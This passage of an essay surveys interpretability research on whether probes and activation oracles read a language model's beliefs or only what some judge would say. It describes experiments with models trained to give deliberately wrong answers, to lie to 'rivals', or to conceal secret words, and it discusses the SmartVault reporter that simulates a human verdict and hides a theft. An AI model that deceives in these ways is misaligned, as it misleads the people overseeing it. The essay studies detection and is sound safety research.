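- *Coherence.* The state should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and it should handle "and" and "not" sensibly.
- *Uniformity.* One way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
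- *Use.* The model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to say. Suppose we alter the state that registers that umbrellas keep people dry. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use.

Accuracy and coherence come from the same tradition as Davidson's and Lewis's principles. Herrmann and Levinstein compare accuracy to charity, but they ask for true beliefs where Lewis asks for reasonable ones, because truth is easier to check. They admit that requiring uniformity goes against the spirit of theories on which belief needs no inner representation. They defend it on practical grounds, because if a model registered truth differently for every subject, we couldn't read its beliefs on subjects where we don't know the answers. Real models may not be very uniform. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025)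 reports that the usual methods fail to find reliable signals of truth.

Those methods mostly use probes, which are small separate models that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's activations. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had selected for accuracy alone. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent of the time when the sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

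Separating truth from what people believe is harder than adding negations, because a test of accuracy needs statements that nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "true and believed by most Westerners", which coincides with "true" on such statements. Testing for coherence doesn't help much, since the opinions of most Westerners are fairly coherent too. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition that one leading method relies on. They expect later methods of this kind to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

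Even all four conditions together may not be enough. The AI with the human simulator has one state that registers where the diamond is and another that registers what a person would say. On undisputed cases both are accurate and coherent, and both might be uniform. The use condition distinguishes them, but it picks out the second state, because the simulator answers questions from it. If we tested only undisputed cases, we would mistake that state for the AI's belief about the diamond. The conditions can show whether a state is about the diamond or about the human verdict only if the experiment includes cases where the truth and the verdict differ.

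### Classifiers that behave identically

In 2024 Samuel Marks posed a problem much like that of the two reporters. Two classifiers give the same answers on all the data we have, but one classifies as we intended and the other will make mistakes on other data. We have to tell which is which without any labelled example on which they disagree. In one of Marks's cases, the good classifier sorts statements by whether they are true, and the bad one by whether clever people think they are true.

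Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT that solves an easier case. They trained a classifier on top of a small language model to identify professions, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender and profession always coincided. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's answers matched gender 87 per cent of the time and profession only 62 per cent.

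SHIFT can reveal this fault without the balanced set. It breaks the network's activations down into features, which are patterns of activity that ideally each respond to one recognisable property of the input, such as a female pronoun. The researchers took the 67 features that most affected the classifier's answers and judged, from the text that activated each one, that 55 of them related to gender. When they switched those 55 off, accuracy on profession rose to 89 per cent. Retraining the final layer on the original biographies then raised it to 93 per cent, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

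The features came from a much wider collection of text, in which some nurses are men. A critic might say that this text supplied the cases that the biographies lacked. Marks thinks the biographies would have been enough, because a feature that responds to "she" and "her" is easy to recognise. The biographies couldn't strictly rule out a feature for female pronouns that refer to nurses, but Marks considers that a crazy hypothesis. We make the same kind of judgement when we say people believe emeralds are green and not grue, so SHIFT depends on something like Lewis's naturalness.

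Dismissing one of the hypotheses as crazy is much harder when they are "true" and "true according to clever people". Features for these two properties would respond to the same undisputed statements. Marks expected SHIFT to fail here, because a hard question about the classifier would become an equally hard question about its features. Marks suggested interpreting a feature by its connections with other features as well as by the text that activates it. For example, it would be a warning sign if a feature for how clever the questioner is helped determine whether a reporter said "yes".

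### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of error when the name was "Bob". In one of their 12 sets of questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he says that 25 + 13 = 48 is true and 25 + 13 = 38 is false. They trained eight language models on each set, producing 96 quirky models.

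The researchers then trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that gets the order exactly backwards scores 0. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method therefore recovered

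(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the gap, or 75 per cent with unrounded figures. Without the change from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89 per cent.

A model that gives Bob's wrong answer often still contains information about the right one, much as the SmartVault's predictor represents a theft that the human simulator doesn't report. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the right answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give.

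Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe trained only on Alice's prompts could be tracking either the correct answer or the output the model is about to give. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts distinguishes these possibilities. But because Alice is always right, no test can distinguish the correct answer from what Alice would say. A probe that tracked Alice's opinion would get the same score, but it wouldn't help the vault's owner in a robbery that fooled Alice.

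### Oracles that answer in English

A probe gives only a score, but in *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. They trained these oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: describing the instructions that the other model was following, answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and predicting the words that came before or after the activations.

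The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information, though the oracles had never been trained on activations from such models. Other researchers had trained 20 models to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle that received activations from these models named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internals. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method 52 per cent.

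An activation oracle is very close to a real SmartVault reporter. It answers questions using another network's internal state, and it learns from questions whose answers its trainers already know. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that text alone, much as the human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and ignores the rest. The test with secret words guards against this, because the word isn't in the text. It shows whether an oracle can find hidden information, but not whether "true" in the oracle's answers means true or only that people would say so.

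### Truth and prescribed answers

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily a probe's training can fail to settle what the probe detects. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With allies, the true digit and the answer the game prescribes are the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either.

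Jayabahu rewarded the language model Gemma-2-9B for playing well until it gave rivals the wrong digit every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals when scored against the true digit, and 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 when scored against the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true digit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude from its score of 0.006 that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

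In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals. Both probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Like reporters, then, probes can agree on the cases seen and differ on others, so an interpreter who uses a probe to decide what a reporter believes must first find out what the probe measures.

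The successful probe might have been detecting a leftover copy of the prompt, which states the digit. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the digit by comparing two numbers. Probes could detect a stated digit by layer 4 but an inferred digit only after layer 16, which suggests that they were not just detecting a copy of the prompt. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in this version.

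It is also unclear whether the probe's signal, though perfectly accurate within the game, meets the condition of use. When Jayabahu pushed Gemma's activations along the probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Gemma must use the digit somehow, since it couldn't reliably give the wrong one otherwise, but it may rely on a different representation of the digit from the one the probe reads.

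### The model's own verdict

If a probe for truth is really reading something else, one candidate is the model's own opinion. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each whether it believed its answer was correct. This gives four kinds of answer:

| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
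|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Right answers are usually ones that the model endorses, so researchers who compare right and wrong answers are mostly comparing A with D. If μ stands for the average activations in each group, then

μA − μD = ½[(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)] + ½[(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)].

The first half of the sum compares right answers with wrong ones, and the second compares endorsed answers with rejected ones. A probe built from A and D mixes the two comparisons. Testing it on groups B and C shows which one matters more, because a probe for correctness should rank B above C and a probe for the model's opinion should rank C above B.

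Lu found that such probes often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. Lu also built probes from all the right and wrong answers, without using the model's opinions. When built on one subject and tested on the other, these probes followed the model's opinion in all eight comparisons. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar result in conversation, where, after the user spoke again, a probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept.

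This is bad news for someone who wants a truth detector, but more encouraging for an interpretationist. A believer can be wrong, so a state that tracks the model's mistakes is a better candidate for its belief than one that tracks the correct answers. But Lu learned the model's opinion by asking it a question, and its "yes" can be interpreted in the same two ways as a reporter's.

### What Darwin would have said

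In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because all the statements were false, the two sets differed in whether the character would have believed them but not in whether they were true.

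The truth probe was scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Training a large Llama model to play Darwin raised the scores of falsehoods Darwin would have believed by only 0.05. The direction in the activations that separated what Darwin would endorse from what he would reject was also almost exactly at right angles to the direction for truth. So the probe wasn't simply measuring what Darwin would say.

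The models' behaviour was consistent with this. When challenged, they stood by the character's false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time, often backing down without dropping the role. For comparison, the researchers gave the same Llama model a kind of training that can make a model endorse harmful views on unrelated subjects. Falsehoods about historical atrocities then rose by 0.28, and the model stood by its false statements 56 per cent of the time.

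Still, the probe was trained on statements that educated people today agree about. It could be detecting what a well-informed person today would say, and the experiment used exactly the cases where that differs from what Darwin would have said. Other experiments leave out the model's honest mistakes, which might help tell the two reporters apart. For instance, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards every question on which the model's usual answer is false, which makes sense if the aim is to catch a model contradicting what it knows.

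Surprising facts would make a better test. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives models examples that are obviously true or false, then tests them on claims such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true but sounds wrong. Further training on text did not steadily improve the models' ability to distinguish true claims from ones that merely sound true. The experiment measured only the models' answers, but researchers could use the same claims to test a probe.

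### Where a model keeps other people's beliefs

A human simulator has to work out what somebody else would believe. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how models do this. They gave models short stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then copied parts of a model's internal state from one story to another and watched how its answers changed.

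The experiments revealed two separate mechanisms. One stores a colour without marking it as belief or reality. Replacing its contents changed the answer about the real cup almost as much as the answer about Anna's belief. The other selects which colour to report when the model reaches the question. Copying its activity from a belief question about one story into a reality question about another made the model report the colour Anna believed the cup to be in the second story, not a colour from the first.

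Researchers could look for the same mechanism in a reporter. If the reporter selects its answer to "Is the diamond there?" with the mechanism it uses for "Does the guard think the diamond is there?", that would support the human-verdict reading, especially if it uses a different mechanism when asked about other objects in the room. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

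The result might be ambiguous, however. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied stories in which a character misses a change and is left with an out-of-date belief. They found components that signal when her belief no longer matches the world. Much the same components respond to an out-of-date photograph, and to a copied variable that keeps its old value in a computer program. Adding the signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories changed the model's answers slightly more than adding the signal from the belief stories did.

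An out-of-date photograph closely resembles the film that hides the theft in the SmartVault. If these components were active when the simulator said "yes", we still wouldn't know whether its answer depended on what a person would believe or only on what the camera shows. To find out, we would need cases where a person doesn't believe the camera.

### Whose verdict is left?

Each of these experiments separates the truth from somebody's verdict, but somebody else's verdict still matches the truth every time.

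| Experiment | Verdict that can differ from the truth | Verdict that always matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Bob's | Alice's |
| Jayabahu | The answer prescribed for a rival | That of anyone who reads the prompt |
| Lu | The model's own | That of whoever wrote the answer key |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | A historical character's | A well-informed person's today |
| Steele and colleagues | Anna's | That of anyone who reads the story |

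This is hard to avoid because researchers need to know the truth to label their data. They can rule out a reporter that simulates someone who knows less than they do, but not one that simulates the researchers themselves.

Researchers could test whether a probe tracks more than expert opinion by using questions that nobody can answer yet. They could record a model's activations on 1,000 questions about next year's laboratory results, along with experts' predictions. Suppose the experts get 200 wrong, and a probe trained on settled questions gets 150 of those 200 right. The probe would be tracking something better than expert opinion. It might still be tracking the opinion of an imaginary judge who knew as much as the model, but a reporter that simulated such a judge would rarely mislead the vault's owner.

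### What could validate a reading?

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to persuade many people that an AI is dangerous. Suppose developers train an extra output to report honestly what the AI expects, and it reports that a certain action will have terrible consequences, but nobody can understand how, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that this would lead anyone to take costly action, however well supported the method was. Evidence from internals would be more persuasive if developers could read the AI's reasoning, the reasoning looked malign, and the malign parts predicted what the AI did.

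Sturgeon and colleagues found a modest link of this kind. Their models defended about 7 per cent of statements with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those with scores one standard deviation above. They also warn against relying on either kind of evidence alone, because the models' statements made them seem to believe what their characters believed, while the probes missed some of the effects of the harmful training.

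For an interpretationist who treats mechanism as evidence of what a system would do, experiments on internals can help developers decide which cases to test. Suppose they use a probe on 10,000 of the SmartVault's plans and find 20 in which the predictor seems to register a theft but the reporter answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there. The developers could carry out one of those plans with a worthless stone on the pedestal, then check whether the stone was still there. If it was gone, they would have evidence that anyone could understand, and more reason to trust the probe about the other 19.

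Redwood's argument is about what will convince people, so it doesn't show that content depends only on behaviour. Goldsmiths tested gold with acid long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, but a metal is gold because of its atomic number, not because of how it reacts to acid. Similarly, we might need behaviour to check our methods of reading internals even if mechanism helps to fix content.

Researchers could then apply checked methods to reporters that agree on every input. Suppose a method correctly identifies the simulator in 98 of 100 pairs, each made up of a translator and a simulator whose answers eventually diverge. We would then have good reason to trust its result about which of two reporters was simulating the judge who never misses a flicker, though their answers could not confirm it.

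But the method would have learned to detect how a reporter computes its answers, not what those answers are about. An interpretationist would still need a principle connecting the computation to what the answers are about, and behavioural checks on the method can't provide one.
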